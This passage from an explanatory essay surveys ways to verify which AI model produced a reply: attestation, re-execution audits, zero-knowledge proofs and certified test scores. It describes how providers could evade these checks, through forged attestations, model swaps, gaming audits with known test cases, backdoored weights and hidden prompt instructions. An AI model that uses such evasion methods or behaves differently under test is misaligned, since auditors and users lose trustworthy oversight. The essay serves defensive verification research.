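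The customer now has to trust the cloud company. De Meulemeester and colleagues list data-centre insiders, tampering during delivery and legal orders as ways an attacker could gain access. A cloud company has little obvious reason to help a tenant pass off B as A, but it might have to hand over data to a government. When the cloud company is also the provider, as Google is for Gemini, moving the model to its data centre still leaves the provider holding the machine. An auditor or another company would have to hold it instead.

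The customer also needs evidence of where the machine is. An Intel quote shows that the chip is genuine but not where it is. According to *Physical integrity*, a quote from an ordinary protected virtual machine in Google's cloud looks the same as one from a basement laboratory running Google's published firmware, because Google adds no signature identifying the machine as its own. Microsoft's Azure adds one. Only Amazon can issue attestations for its Nitro Enclaves, so those attestations also identify the operator, but Nitro doesn't encrypt memory and offers no protection against an Amazon insider with physical access.

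Intel has published a more general method, Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which the operator signs an identifier for each chip it holds. Intel hadn't yet released the tools for it when the essay appeared. In another scheme, Proof of Cloud, human witnesses confirm that a particular provider has a particular chip. Customers can also keep their own list of approved chips, which Chuang and colleagues suggest as the stricter option.

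With any of these methods, a key stolen from some other machine is no longer enough, because the forged quote would name a chip that isn't on the list. A key stolen from an approved chip would still work. Intel's design allows for this with a factory reset, which gives the machine a new identifier so that the old endorsement lapses, but the operator has to know that a reset is needed and keep the attacker away afterwards. Every blockchain network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already required more than a valid attestation for admission or added such a requirement.

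### Several vendors or operators at once

Apple requires attestations from two independent vendors, which protects against a single stolen key but not against a weakness that both vendors share. TEE.fail, for example, worked against both Intel and AMD chips because both use deterministic encryption. Someone who can open the case may also be able to reach both vendors' components.

If several operators run the same request and the customer compares the results, one honest operator is enough to reveal that another has returned something different, at least where honest runs should agree. But each added operator makes privacy worse. With three operators, the question about the medicines sits on three companies' machines, and one broken TEE is enough to leak it.

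## What do re-execution and combined schemes add?

A signed receipt can contain a false model name, but a detailed enough receipt lets others check it. Suppose the receipt for the reply about the two medicines contains hashes of model A's weights and of the full input, plus the seed and serving software version. An auditor who has those weights and that input can run model A again. If A gives a different paragraph under the same conditions, the provider has signed a false statement, and anyone else with the same materials can confirm it.

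Like a prover, the auditor needs only a single pass over the finished text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) notes that this pass often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generating the text did.

### Re-running a random sample

The auditor doesn't have to repeat every call. Suppose the provider makes 10,000 calls and secretly uses model B for 500 of them, or 5%. The auditor picks 100 receipts at random, or 1%, and re-runs them. Each has a 95% chance of being an honest one, so the chance of catching at least one false receipt is

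1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

The result depends on the number of re-runs and hardly at all on the total number of calls, so the same 100 re-runs would work almost as well for 10 million calls. Rare cheating is much harder to catch. If the provider swapped the model in only ten of the 10,000 calls, the audit would have just under a 10% chance of catching it. If the provider swapped it in only one call, the chance would be 1%.

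The calculation assumes that the auditor has a complete list of calls and chooses from it at random after the provider has signed the receipts. It also assumes that the auditor has the weights and is allowed to read customers' prompts. Most importantly, it assumes that every false receipt fails the re-run and every honest one passes. If a re-run exposed only a tenth of the false receipts, the chance of catching the provider would fall from 99.4% to 39%.

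### Honest runs that don't match

Honest receipts can fail re-execution because of GPU rounding. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt through a large Qwen3 model produced 80 different replies, even though the model always picked the most likely token. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a milder case, in which 16 of 20 repeated runs matched the first run token for token.

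*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's internal values instead of its words. Every 32 tokens, the provider takes the output of the last layer, a list of several thousand numbers, and records the 128 largest with their positions. It uses the largest because they change little when the order of additions changes, while small values can vanish when two nearly equal numbers cancel. The provider encodes the 128 points as a 258-byte polynomial. The verifier runs the model over the prompt and reply, finds its own 128 largest values and compares them with the record. It rejects the reply if more than 38 differ in their exponent (the part of a floating-point number that sets its size) or if the remaining digits differ too much.

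In honest runs on different GPUs and with different attention software, at most 28 exponents differed. At least 125 differed when another model had written the text, and even a short hidden instruction to praise tacos changed at least 67. The tests therefore produced no false alarms and no misses. Recording the fingerprints took 0.26 milliseconds per token.

Those tests covered 16-bit numbers passed off as 32-bit ones, but Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit models. Karvonen and colleagues write that TOPLOC's fixed threshold misses changes as small as quantization. A provider can also pass every check by having model B write the paragraph, then running model A over it once and recording A's fingerprints. The provider still has to run A, but only in the faster reading mode.

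### Sharing the seed

Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, also checks how the provider chose each token. Many serving programs add random noise to every token's score and pick the highest total. The seed determines the noise, so a verifier who knows it can repeat the draw:

total = score + temperature × noise
gap = highest total − total of the token the provider chose

Suppose the verifier gets 18.12 for "with", 18.11 for "after" and 14.90 for "never". If the provider's reply contains "after", the gap is 0.01, which rounding could explain. If it contains "never", the gap is 3.22, which is very suspicious. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares that average with those from honest runs.

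More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. With 300 tokens, the test separated 4-bit models from honest ones almost perfectly (AUC above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). A subtler shortcut, storing the model's record of earlier tokens in 8 bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. So the test can be used to judge a provider from a batch of replies, but a 200-token answer about two medicines may be too short to give a reliable result by itself.

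The test was weaker when the provider and verifier used different GPUs. With different GPUs, it couldn't reliably tell a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 for one mixture-of-experts model. Either using the same hardware or giving more weight to rare large gaps solved this.

Customers of open-weight models can already use Token-DiFR without a seed by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness from sampling. But a dishonest provider could use the real model only for temperature-zero requests. Checking ordinary replies requires knowing the seed and sampling procedure. Letting the customer pick the seed also limits the provider's ability to resample until it gets an answer it prefers.

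### Matching every bit

If honest runs matched exactly, a single different bit would be evidence of cheating. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes GPU programs that always add numbers in the same order. All 10,000 runs on two H100 machines gave identical results, and the programs kept 95 to 98% of normal speed. Results from an A100 never matched those from an H100, so the verifier needs the same type of GPU. The team also had to turn on error correction after faulty memory caused differences.

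*LLM-42* (2026) describes a server that generates tokens normally, repeats the calculation in a fixed order and, before the user sees the tokens, discards any that differ.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that ordinary serving software is often repeatable already. It gave identical results when these conditions stayed the same:

- the type of GPU
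- the weights, in the number format actually served
- the way the provider divides the model among GPUs
- the software versions
- the number of requests in the batch at each step

Only the last usually changes while the server runs, and recording it takes one whole number per step. The content of the other requests made no difference. If the server reads some prompts while writing other replies, the record also needs the lengths of the texts. The exceptions were some models with integer weights, whose software let processors add their results in whatever order they finished.

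Cankaya also built a program that imitates GPU rounding on ordinary processors, so the verifier doesn't need the provider's hardware. For one attention block of Qwen3-4B, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers exactly. It doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models.

Cankaya estimates that re-running 3,200 sequences would have a 96% chance of catching a provider that falsified 0.1% of its records. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, this would keep about 30 server processors busy for a day, allowing for slow emulation. However, the 3,200 sequences come from 50 batches of 64. If the provider falsified whole batches, the audit would have only 50 independent samples and about a 5% chance of catching it.

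| Method | What the provider supplies | Result in tests | Cost to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | No errors, but 8-bit models hard to detect | 0.26 ms per token |
| Token-DiFR | A known seed | 4-bit weights detected within 300 tokens | None |
| Activation-DiFR | Compressed internal values | 4-bit weights detected within 2 tokens | Under half a byte per token on matched hardware |
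| EigenAI | Fixed software, GPU type and seed | 10,000 identical runs | 2 to 5% slower matrix products |
| Cankaya's method | A record of the conditions above | Identical runs, except with some integer formats | One number per step |

### Auditing a closed model

Every method in the table requires the verifier to have the weights, so customers of closed models can't use any of them. They suit customers of open-weight models, auditors with contractual access, and providers checking their own servers.

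*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) lets an auditor test such a provider without access to the model's weights. The provider publishes a commitment to a high-precision version of its model, and with each reply it commits to the token scores it calculated. The auditor poses as an ordinary customer, receives a reply, and only then asks for evidence. The provider must run the high-precision model on the same tokens and prove how far the resulting scores are from the committed ones.

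For Llama 3 70B, the two sets of token probabilities differed by more than 0.1 at 0.017% of positions in honest 16-bit runs. The share rose to 1.7% with 8-bit numbers and to 11% when a much smaller Llama answered instead. The test flagged 42% to 99% of individual replies from substituted models, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of those from 8-bit versions. In the audit of 100 receipts described earlier, a detection rate of 1.3% would reduce the chance of catching the provider to about 6%.

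Guo and colleagues make up for this with more audits. If the provider cheats on 10% of requests and the test detects 1% of those, a 95% chance of catching it takes

ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.10 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000 audits

The estimated false-alarm rate is below one in 100,000, but this is an extrapolation, since none of the honest replies tested failed the check. Serving slowed by 1% or less. The check took 400 to 900 times as long as ordinary inference, but a provider would need it for only a tiny share of requests.

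The abstract describes auditing without trusted hardware, but the prototype ran its check inside an Intel TDX environment. The auditor therefore has to trust Intel's chip instead of the provider, and an operator who can forge TDX attestations can fake a passing result. A cryptographic proof could replace the chip but would require more computation.

### Results that stand unless challenged

Some schemes accept every result by default and re-run the request only if someone objects. In EigenAI, the provider puts down a deposit, signs a receipt, and publishes it with an encrypted copy of the request and reply. Anyone may challenge the result during a fixed period. If someone does, a committee re-runs the request in TEEs, and each member votes on whether the new reply matches the original byte for byte. If fewer than two thirds side with the provider, it loses its deposit.

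Let G be the gain from cheating, S the deposit and π the chance of a successful challenge. Cheating loses money on average when

(1 − π) × G < π × S

If a swap gains the provider $10 and the deposit is $990, a chance of being caught above 1% is enough to deter it. Nobody has to check every reply, as long as the provider believes that someone might check any of them.

*Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system, opML, in which the two sides narrow their dispute to one operation. They compare their results halfway through the calculation to find which half contains the first disagreement, then repeat the comparison on that half. For a million operations, this takes about 20 rounds. The referee then has to run only the disputed operation rather than the whole model.

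These schemes replace trust in the provider with trust that at least one honest challenger is watching and able to act. Challengers need the weights, the input, suitable hardware and often a deposit of their own, and they must finish before the challenge period ends, typically seven days in opML. If nobody challenges the false reply about the medicines, it becomes final. Even a successful challenge may come too late for a patient who took the advice that evening.

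Alves and colleagues write that one honest replica is enough to detect fraud, but their design for punishing it assumes that honest members control at least two thirds of the committee's deposits. A broken TEE could also expose customers' requests, even if the committee's vote is still correct. Committee members' TEEs receive shares of a common decryption key after passing attestation, so an attacker with a forged attestation could collect the shares and read every request encrypted with that key.

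### TEEs with random proofs

Chan and colleagues' design combines attestation, disputes and zero-knowledge proofs. A TEE produces the reply with an attestation, and the customer can provisionally accept the reply within about half a second. Others can challenge it for a fixed period. The system also demands proofs at random, with a probability of about 1%.

If someone steals the chip's attestation key, the provider can serve model B with forged attestations. The customer has no extra protection during the first half second, because provisional acceptance depends on the chip alone. After that, a challenger or a random proof can still expose the swap. A reply that survives the whole period has passed more than one kind of check, so the customer needs to trust the chip maker less, as long as the later checks work.

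The paper leaves gaps in those checks. The provider publishes the reply but only a hash of the question, so a watcher who never saw the question can't re-run it. In practice, the customer may be the only one able to challenge a reply. The random proofs also cover less than 1% of replies, because the paper's algorithm has a 1% chance of checking each batch, and the provider then proves only one reply from it. In a batch of 100, any particular false reply has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being selected for proof.

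The attestation covers the question, reply and nonce, so it reveals a swap to model B only if the approved program also hashes the weights. The proofs also reintroduce the mismatch between floating-point models and their integer surrogates, so an honest provider could lose its deposit if the surrogate produced a different word from the original model.

Chan and colleagues' performance figures come from simulations. They report an average delay of 0.8 seconds when 1% of replies are proved, compared with more than 1,200 seconds for a proof alone. By their own formula, the proofs would add at least 12 seconds to the average.

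### Verification through private inference

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) builds on methods that let a provider run a model on a prompt it can't read. In one of these, secure multi-party computation, two or more parties each hold a random-looking share of the data and compute together. None of them can read the prompt unless they all combine their shares.

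The customer hides three test tokens at random positions in the prompt and instructs the model to process them separately from the real text. A trusted party has already calculated the correct scores for these tokens. If the provider runs model B, the scores are wrong. In the tests, rounding changed the correct model's scores by at most 10.9 in total, while even one step of fine-tuning changed them by at least 471.

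With a 100-token prompt, a provider has about a 1 in 177,000 chance of guessing where the test tokens are. But it can skip one token at random and pass 97% of the time, because it will probably skip a real one. Pal and colleagues' second version therefore adds one of 100 secret patterns of noise to all the real tokens. The customer runs a small program that tries to recognise the pattern in the results at every position, so a provider that skipped a token has to guess the pattern.

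The program recognises the pattern about 99% of the time. If that rate applies independently to each of 128 tokens, the chance that all of them pass is 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. The strict rule in the paper would then reject most honest replies, so a usable version would need to tolerate some errors.

On Llama 2 7B, the second version took 22 seconds per token, about 15 times faster than zkLLM. A 200-token reply would still take about 75 minutes. The comparison is out of date, since Sable is far faster even on a much larger model. But unlike Sable, private inference hides the question about the medicines from the companies that answer it.

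The customer no longer has to trust any single provider, but must trust that the parties won't all collude. If they do, they can read the question and find the test tokens, so privacy and verification fail together. Using a TEE to hide the prompt similarly depends on the chip keeping its memory secret. As long as it does, the test tokens can still expose model B even if an attacker forges the attestation. An operator who can read that memory can run model A on the three test tokens and model B on everything else.

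## What can correct execution say about whether an output is true, fair or safe?

Suppose the customer has a receipt with a valid signature, an attestation from a chip that nobody has tampered with, and a cryptographic proof that ties the reply to the commitment C for model A. The reply is "Yes, but only with food." In fact, the two medicines can cause dangerous bleeding when a patient takes them together, even with food.

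All of the evidence is true, but it concerns only the equation y = F(W, x, r), which relates a reply to weights, an input and some random numbers, and has no term for what the medicines do. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes using trusted hardware when a public agency has a language model score grant applications, but states that "Remote attestation does not certify that the model made a good decision." A zero-knowledge proof does not certify this either.

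### Four bad replies that pass every check

The model may be wrong. If model A learned something false about the medicines, an auditor who runs it again will get the same false answer, and the re-run will count as a success.

The input may be false. A patient might type the wrong dose, or a search tool might return an unreliable web page, and the evidence would show only what the model read. In Bicakci's setting, an applicant could also use white text or the file's metadata to hide an instruction to award the maximum score. To let an auditor establish what the model read, Bicakci's design records a hash of the original file, a hash of a cleaned version containing only the readable text, and a list of anything suspicious that the cleaning program found. Cleaning won't catch every hidden instruction, though, and it can't reveal that an applicant invented their results.

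The committed weights may contain a backdoor, a behaviour trained into the model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Suppose model A answers medical questions well but recommends one brand of painkiller whenever the question includes a certain phrase. The backdoor is part of the committed weights, so the provider can still prove that the committed model produced each of these replies. *Confidential Guardian* describes a related attack, called Mirage, on systems that turn people away when the model is uncertain. A dishonest institution trains its model to be less confident about the people it wants to refuse, while keeping overall accuracy high. The paper proposes checking on a reference dataset whether the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and using zero-knowledge proofs to show that the confidence scores come from the deployed model.

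Finally, C may commit to a model that nobody outside the company has examined. A provider could commit to a file of random weights and prove that its gibberish output came from them.

### Proving a test score

Testing a model can reveal wrong answers. If someone can write the test as a computation, the provider can also prove the result. For a test with n questions xᵢ and correct answers aᵢ, the score is

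score = (number of questions for which F(W, xᵢ) = aᵢ) / n

Earlier papers on particular kinds of network had mentioned this use of proofs. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) developed it into a general method and connected the test to the later service. The provider runs the hidden model on a labelled test set and attaches a proof to each answer. Every proof contains a hash of the model's weights, and this hash must be the same in all of them.

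The provider can publish all these proofs so that anyone can count the correct answers, but this also reveals the answers, which a competitor could use to train a copy of the model. Alternatively, the provider can publish only one further proof, showing that all the others are valid and that the score is, say, 94%. But then outsiders can't calculate anything else from the answers. South and colleagues give the example of face recognition, where a model can have a good overall score but do much worse on some groups of people.

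In 2024, the main obstacle was the amount of computing each proof required. For a language model with only 250,000 parameters, one proof took 2,781 seconds and needed a 219-gigabyte proving key. Each proof covered one token, so even a multiple-choice test of 1,000 questions would have taken 32 days. Anthropic's FlashProve is much faster. Its default proof covers one greedy token, which is all a multiple-choice question needs. It takes about 221 seconds to prove 24 requests to a model with 400 billion parameters on one GPU, so 1,000 questions would take roughly two and a half hours. A test that asks for long answers would still take far longer, and someone would also have to turn the marking into a computation.

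### Running the test inside a TEE

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use trusted hardware instead. The provider sends its encrypted weights to a TEE, and the auditor sends encrypted questions and a marking program. Neither side sees the other's material. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, releases a single overall result, and signs an attestation that covers

hash(model), hash(marking program), hash(questions), result

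The attestation then goes into a transparency log.

The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. At the paper's prices, the protected version cost about 48 times as much as the GPU ($5.80 versus $0.12 per 100,000 tokens). The figure of 21.7 times in the paper's introduction compares an unprotected CPU with the GPU. Most of the protected version's extra cost comes from running without a GPU, so the protected GPUs now available should remove nearly all of it.

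The attestation itself takes very little time. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in a poster on attesting properties of models, measured the accuracy of a small image classifier inside Intel's SGX. After a 36-second start-up, the test took 3.5 seconds and the attestation under 6 milliseconds. The same framework can attest a fairness measure, or accuracy on deliberately altered images, because each is computed with ordinary Python code.

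### Linking the score to the reply

A test score helps customers only if it comes from the model that answered them. South and colleagues describe a hypothetical "Volkswagen scenario", named after the carmaker whose diesel engines behaved differently during emissions tests. A vendor fine-tunes a model to be safer, which makes it less capable, and publishes the safety results. The vendor then serves customers the version without the fine-tuning.

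To rule this out, the test result and each reply need to share several values:

```
test result:  C, system prompt, settings, questions, marking program, score
each reply:   C, system prompt, settings, customer's question, reply
```

Long or secret items would appear as hashes. The customer checks that C is the same in both records. In Schnabl and colleagues' system, the TEE that serves customers makes this comparison itself. It downloads the logged test result, hashes the model it has received, and stops if the hashes differ. Each reply then comes with an attestation that covers the model, the prompt, the reply and the test result.

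The same C doesn't show that a safety test still applies if the system prompt has changed. Suppose the provider tests model A with the instruction "If a question concerns combining medicines, tell the user to ask a pharmacist", and the model passes. The provider then serves customers with the instruction "Always give a direct answer". The weights and the commitment haven't changed, but the model no longer behaves as it did in the test. Schnabl and colleagues' reply attestation has no separate field for a system prompt. Bicakci's record covers the prompt template and the scoring rubric, so an auditor could notice if the agency had changed either.

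Schnabl and colleagues also allow a provider to test a smaller, quantized copy of a model and serve the full one, so the customer's test score is for the copy, not the model that replies. Another attestation shows that a known program made the copy from the original, but not that the two behave alike. In the researchers' tests, the 4-bit model scored 51.4% on a broad knowledge test and the 16-bit model scored 58.9%, although they also ran the two with different context sizes.

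### When the provider has seen the questions

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a proved score can mislead badly when the provider knows the test questions in advance. In its hypothetical example, an insurance company saves money by denying claims but must pass an accuracy audit. The company takes the audit's test claims, labels them correctly, and surrounds each one with almost identical claims labelled "deny". It then uses this data to train a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. The tree gets the test claims right and denies nearly everything else.

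One of the researchers' models passed an audit with over 99% accuracy but scored below 30% on new cases drawn from the same population. A company can do this without breaking the cryptography or swapping the model. Even a proof that it trained the model correctly would pass, because it followed the training procedure, but on manipulated data. By adding extra copies of the test cases, the researchers also got the training data past a standard statistical test meant to detect such differences.

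Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published certification schemes and judged six at least partly vulnerable, in several cases because the scheme allows public test sets or doesn't say when the provider sees the data. Their main experiments used decision trees, and their results for neural networks are only preliminary. But a language model that has memorised the answers to a public benchmark has the same advantage, and South and colleagues concede that such a model would pass every check in their system.

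Their remedy is to change the order of events. The provider commits to the model, the auditor then draws the test cases at random, and only then does the provider prove its score. Let t be the highest acceptable error rate, n the number of cases and δ a safety margin. The auditor passes the model if its error on the sample is at most t + δ. A model whose true error exceeds t + 2δ then passes with probability at most

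2e^(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 random test cases, the chance that the error rate on the sample differs from the true rate by more than two percentage points is at most about 0.0007. If the auditor accepts a 5% error rate, the model passes with up to 7% error on the sample, and its true error rate is then almost certainly below 9%.

The auditor needs new cases for every attempt, since the provider has already seen the old ones. It should also limit the number of attempts, because if a provider submitted 100 bad models, each to a fresh test, there could be up to a 7% chance that at least one would pass. Schnabl and colleagues keep the questions inside a TEE, which hides them from the provider as long as the TEE doesn't leak them.

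Random test prompts are unlikely to reveal a backdoor with a rare trigger. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a test with 10,000 prompts has only a 1% chance of including it. The bound above remains correct, because a model that misbehaves on one prompt in a million does have a low error rate. The bound also applies only to the population of prompts that the auditor sampled. A model that does well on medical exam questions may do worse on questions from patients, and a provider that chooses its own test can choose easy questions.

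### Proofs of fairness

A test set covers only the cases in it. For some properties, a stronger proof can cover every input within a certain range, at least for small models that choose between a few fixed answers.

Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, deal with individual fairness, the idea that a model should treat similar people alike. Suppose a bank's model rejects an applicant. FairProof gives the applicant a number ε with the following guarantee:

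the model would reject anyone whose other details differ from yours by at most ε, whatever their sex or race

For each combination of sex and race, the bank measures how far the applicant's other details are from the point where the decision would change. The smallest of these distances is ε. Measuring the exact distance inside a proof would take a lot of computation, so the bank proves a lower bound, which can only understate the model's fairness. On a German credit dataset, a certificate took an average of 1.17 minutes to produce and was 43.5 kilobytes long. The method works only for very small networks, of around 100 parameters, because the number of regions it may have to search grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

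Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, prove a property of groups instead. Statistical parity compares how often the model says yes to each group:

Δ = |P(yes | group 0) − P(yes | group 1)|

If a bank approves 60% of men and 45% of women, Δ is 0.15. FairZK calculates an upper bound on this gap from the weights and a few public statistics, such as the difference between the groups' average incomes. Roughly speaking, each layer can enlarge a difference between its inputs by at most a factor that depends on its weights. The proof therefore doesn't require running the model on any applicants, and the bound holds for any population with those statistics. A proof for a network with 47 million parameters took 343 seconds.

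Someone still has to choose the definition of fairness. A bank that approves equal shares of men and women satisfies statistical parity, but it fails equal opportunity, another common definition, if it rejects a larger share of the women who would have repaid than of the men. A FairProof certificate guarantees that changing only an applicant's race wouldn't change the decision, but the model can still disadvantage a group through details that correlate with race, such as a postcode. A model that rejects every applicant satisfies all three definitions.

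### What a robustness certificate covers

A model is locally robust at an input x₀ if small changes to that input can't change its answer:

for every x within distance ε of x₀, class(x) = class(x₀)

Testing cannot establish this, because there are infinitely many such inputs, but calculating bounds on the model's output can. Suppose a tiny model flags a medical question as high risk when the score 3a − 2b + 1 is above zero, where a and b are numbers that describe the question. At a = 1 and b = 0.5, the score is 3. If each number can change by at most 0.1, the lowest possible score is 3 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.6 + 1 = 2.5, so the model will flag every question in that range.

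Larger networks also have curved activation functions. A method called CROWN encloses each curve between two straight lines and carries the resulting bounds through the layers. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) turns this method into a proof system called PANDA, in which the provider must prove that each line stays on the correct side of its curve over a whole range. For the S-shaped curves in common use, Zhong and colleagues show that it is enough to check the two ends of the range and the two points where the curve has the same slope as the line.

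For networks with 2.9 million parameters that recognise handwritten digits, PANDA produced proofs in about four to five and a half minutes, and checking took 10 to 14 seconds. For a small network that sorts medical questions into high and low risk, a proof took 23 seconds. The timed version left out the steps that hide the weights. Zhong and colleagues expect those steps to lengthen proving by a small constant factor.

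The certificate doesn't show that the answer is right. A model that labels every question "low risk" is robust at every input and for every ε. The certificate also applies to a single input, so a hospital can't treat a certificate for one patient's question as evidence about the next. It also depends on how the designers measure distance. Replacing a medicine's name with a similar-looking one may be a small change to the text but fatal for the patient, so a safe model should change its answer. A missing certificate doesn't prove that the model is at fault, because CROWN's bounds are conservative and fail to certify some inputs where the model is robust.

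All these systems handle models far smaller than a modern language model. Even for a small model, a proof system couldn't check the claim "The answer is safe for this patient", because there is no agreed formula for it.

### Certificates that rounding can break

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) points out that the mathematics behind these certificates usually assumes exact real numbers, whereas computers round. Suppose a model keeps its answer as long as a score stays at or above zero, and the true lower bound on the score is −0.004. A proof system that works with two decimal places may round this bound to 0.00, and the check then passes even though the answer can change.

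In September 2026, Das, Ng and colleagues reported in *Azkaban* that earlier zero-knowledge certification protocols had overlooked this problem. A proof could be cryptographically valid even though the certificate was unsound, meaning that the certificate could attest to a property the model doesn't have. Proof systems make the problem worse because their whole-number arithmetic loses more precision than the arithmetic in ordinary software. Azkaban calculates with intervals wide enough to contain the exact result despite rounding. Its developers report that it is also up to 100 times faster than the best earlier protocol for individual fairness and handles much larger models.

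Azkaban's developers believe it is the first system to prove robustness in zero knowledge. Zhong and colleagues disagree, since FairProof's method can already do so for very small networks. They also say PANDA is faster than Azkaban and makes much smaller proofs. But PANDA has no guarantee against rounding errors. Its developers rely on tests in which PANDA certified every input that CROWN had certified. They tested no other inputs, so the tests couldn't show whether PANDA would certify an input that CROWN would reject, which is the dangerous mistake.

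Software that uses no cryptography has had similar trouble. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found that attackers could exploit earlier certifiers in some circumstances, and wrote a certifier whose code they proved correct.

### Do such proofs lend false authority?

A patient who sees "cryptographically verified" next to an answer about medicines may well assume that a doctor would agree with it. Proofs could therefore make bad answers more persuasive. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn in a position paper on certified robustness that users' expectations of "guaranteed" claims can become a security risk.

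Experts can make this mistake too. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) examined two cryptographic libraries that had machine-checked proofs and found 13 vulnerabilities. Nine were in code that the proofs didn't cover, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Kobeissi blames unclear communication about what the proofs covered. Proofs about AI models leave out much more, since they don't cover whether the answer is true.

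Defenders of these proofs can reply that the proofs remove one source of doubt and make the others easier to see. Once it is proven that model A wrote the sentence about food, the remaining questions are why it did so and how it passed its safety test. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a user could take the attested reply to a regulator as evidence that the audit was inadequate.

That reply is convincing to an auditor, who will read the statement behind the proof. It's much less convincing to a patient who sees only a green tick, because the tick hides the doubts that the proof was supposed to expose. A provider could instead display the claim, such as "Model A wrote this. With the same instructions, it answered 93% of 10,000 medical questions correctly, and an outside auditor chose the questions after the model was final." The patient could then work out that about one answer in 14 was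 wrong.

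## Which evidence suits a customer, an auditor or a regulator?

A proof of inference would help the patient who asked about two medicines far more than it would help a government that has agreed with a rival to pause AI training. The patient wants to know about one reply, while the government wants to know about every chip the rival owns.

| User | What they can see | Claim they most need to check | Evidence that fits best now |
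|---|---|---|---|
| Customer of a closed model | Their own question and reply | The advertised model wrote this reply | Attestation that covers the weights, from a machine the provider doesn't hold |
| Auditor with confidential access | Weights and logs | The provider serves the model that the auditor tested | Re-runs of randomly chosen replies |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | The provider serves only approved models | Re-runs or proofs of random replies, plus an account of the hardware |
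| State checking a rival | Only what the rival has agreed to show | The rival runs nothing that the agreement forbids | Inspections and counts of chips |

### A customer of a closed model

For everyday use, attestation is more practical than a proof because it usually slows the service by only a few percent. But the customer still has to trust the chip maker, the company that holds the machine, and whoever published the hash of model A's weights.

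A proof would remove the need to trust the chip maker, but it costs too much to attach to every reply. The provider could instead sign a receipt for each reply, keep the input and randomness, and prove only the replies that customers dispute. FlashProve already works on finished requests, as Razzaq explains. No released system yet proves exactly how a large model wrote a whole reply while also hiding the weights. If one did so at 100 times the cost of ordinary inference, and customers disputed one reply in 10,000, proofs would add

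100 / 10,000 = 1%

to the provider's computing costs. The provider would also have to serve the same whole-number model that it proves, or some honest replies would fail. And because few customers would think to dispute a fluent paragraph about medicines, their software would have to challenge some replies at random.

The largest providers don't seem to sell either kind of evidence yet. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) checked documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock as it stood on 22 May 2026. None of the four offered proofs of inference or an API with attested inference, although Google and Amazon rent out machines with TEEs. Anthropic and Google did sign their models' reasoning. When a customer's software sends that reasoning back in a later request, the provider can check that nobody has changed it. This protects the provider, but it doesn't let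 the customer check which model ran.

### How soon proofs could be available

Ansari rated twenty ways of governing AI models while they run. Fifteen were "currently deployable", meaning that a major provider already has the underlying technology in production. These included token counts, rate limits and signed tool calls. TEE attestation was "near-term", or roughly two to three years away, because the technology exists but providers haven't built it into their products. Ansari rated proofs of inference "requires R&D", or roughly five to ten years away, because researchers had demonstrated them for small models only and the overhead was orders of magnitude too high for commercial use.

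Ansari's paper is dated 10 September 2026. Less than two months later, FlashProve and Sable were proving inference for models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, at roughly 40 to 95 times the usual running time. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* dates Attestable's launch to 11 August, before the paper but after the May documentation. Ansari's finding about the four providers probably still holds, since Anthropic released FlashProve only as a research prototype. "Near-term" now seems the better rating for proving disputed or randomly chosen replies, but "requires R&D" still seems right for providing a proof with every reply.

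The ratings are also one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of them, agreed on five, and was one step more cautious on the other two, including signed tool calls.

### An auditor who may inspect the weights

An auditor with access to model A's weights can compute the commitment independently and then re-run a random sample of the provider's receipts. For a sample of 1,000 texts of 4,096 tokens each, from a model the size of the one Solberg tested, Sable proofs would cost about $64 in total GPU time, while re-running the texts in the same software would cost between $1 and $2.

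Proofs are worth the extra money if the auditor can see the weights only on the provider's premises. The auditor can compute the commitment there, leave the weights behind, and check proofs later on an ordinary computer. Sable's proofs gradually leak the weights, so the auditor would have to guard the proofs as carefully as the model.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs for audits on demand, in which an auditor checks a single output, can't see the model's weights, and may want to check the evidence again months later. It prefers proofs of a random sample for a constant stream of outputs, and TEEs for auditors willing to trust a chip maker. In its main example, a bank must show that its declared model calculated a credit risk score from approved data. The auditor receives the proof, the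 key for checking it, a commitment to the model and the root of a hash tree over the approved inputs.

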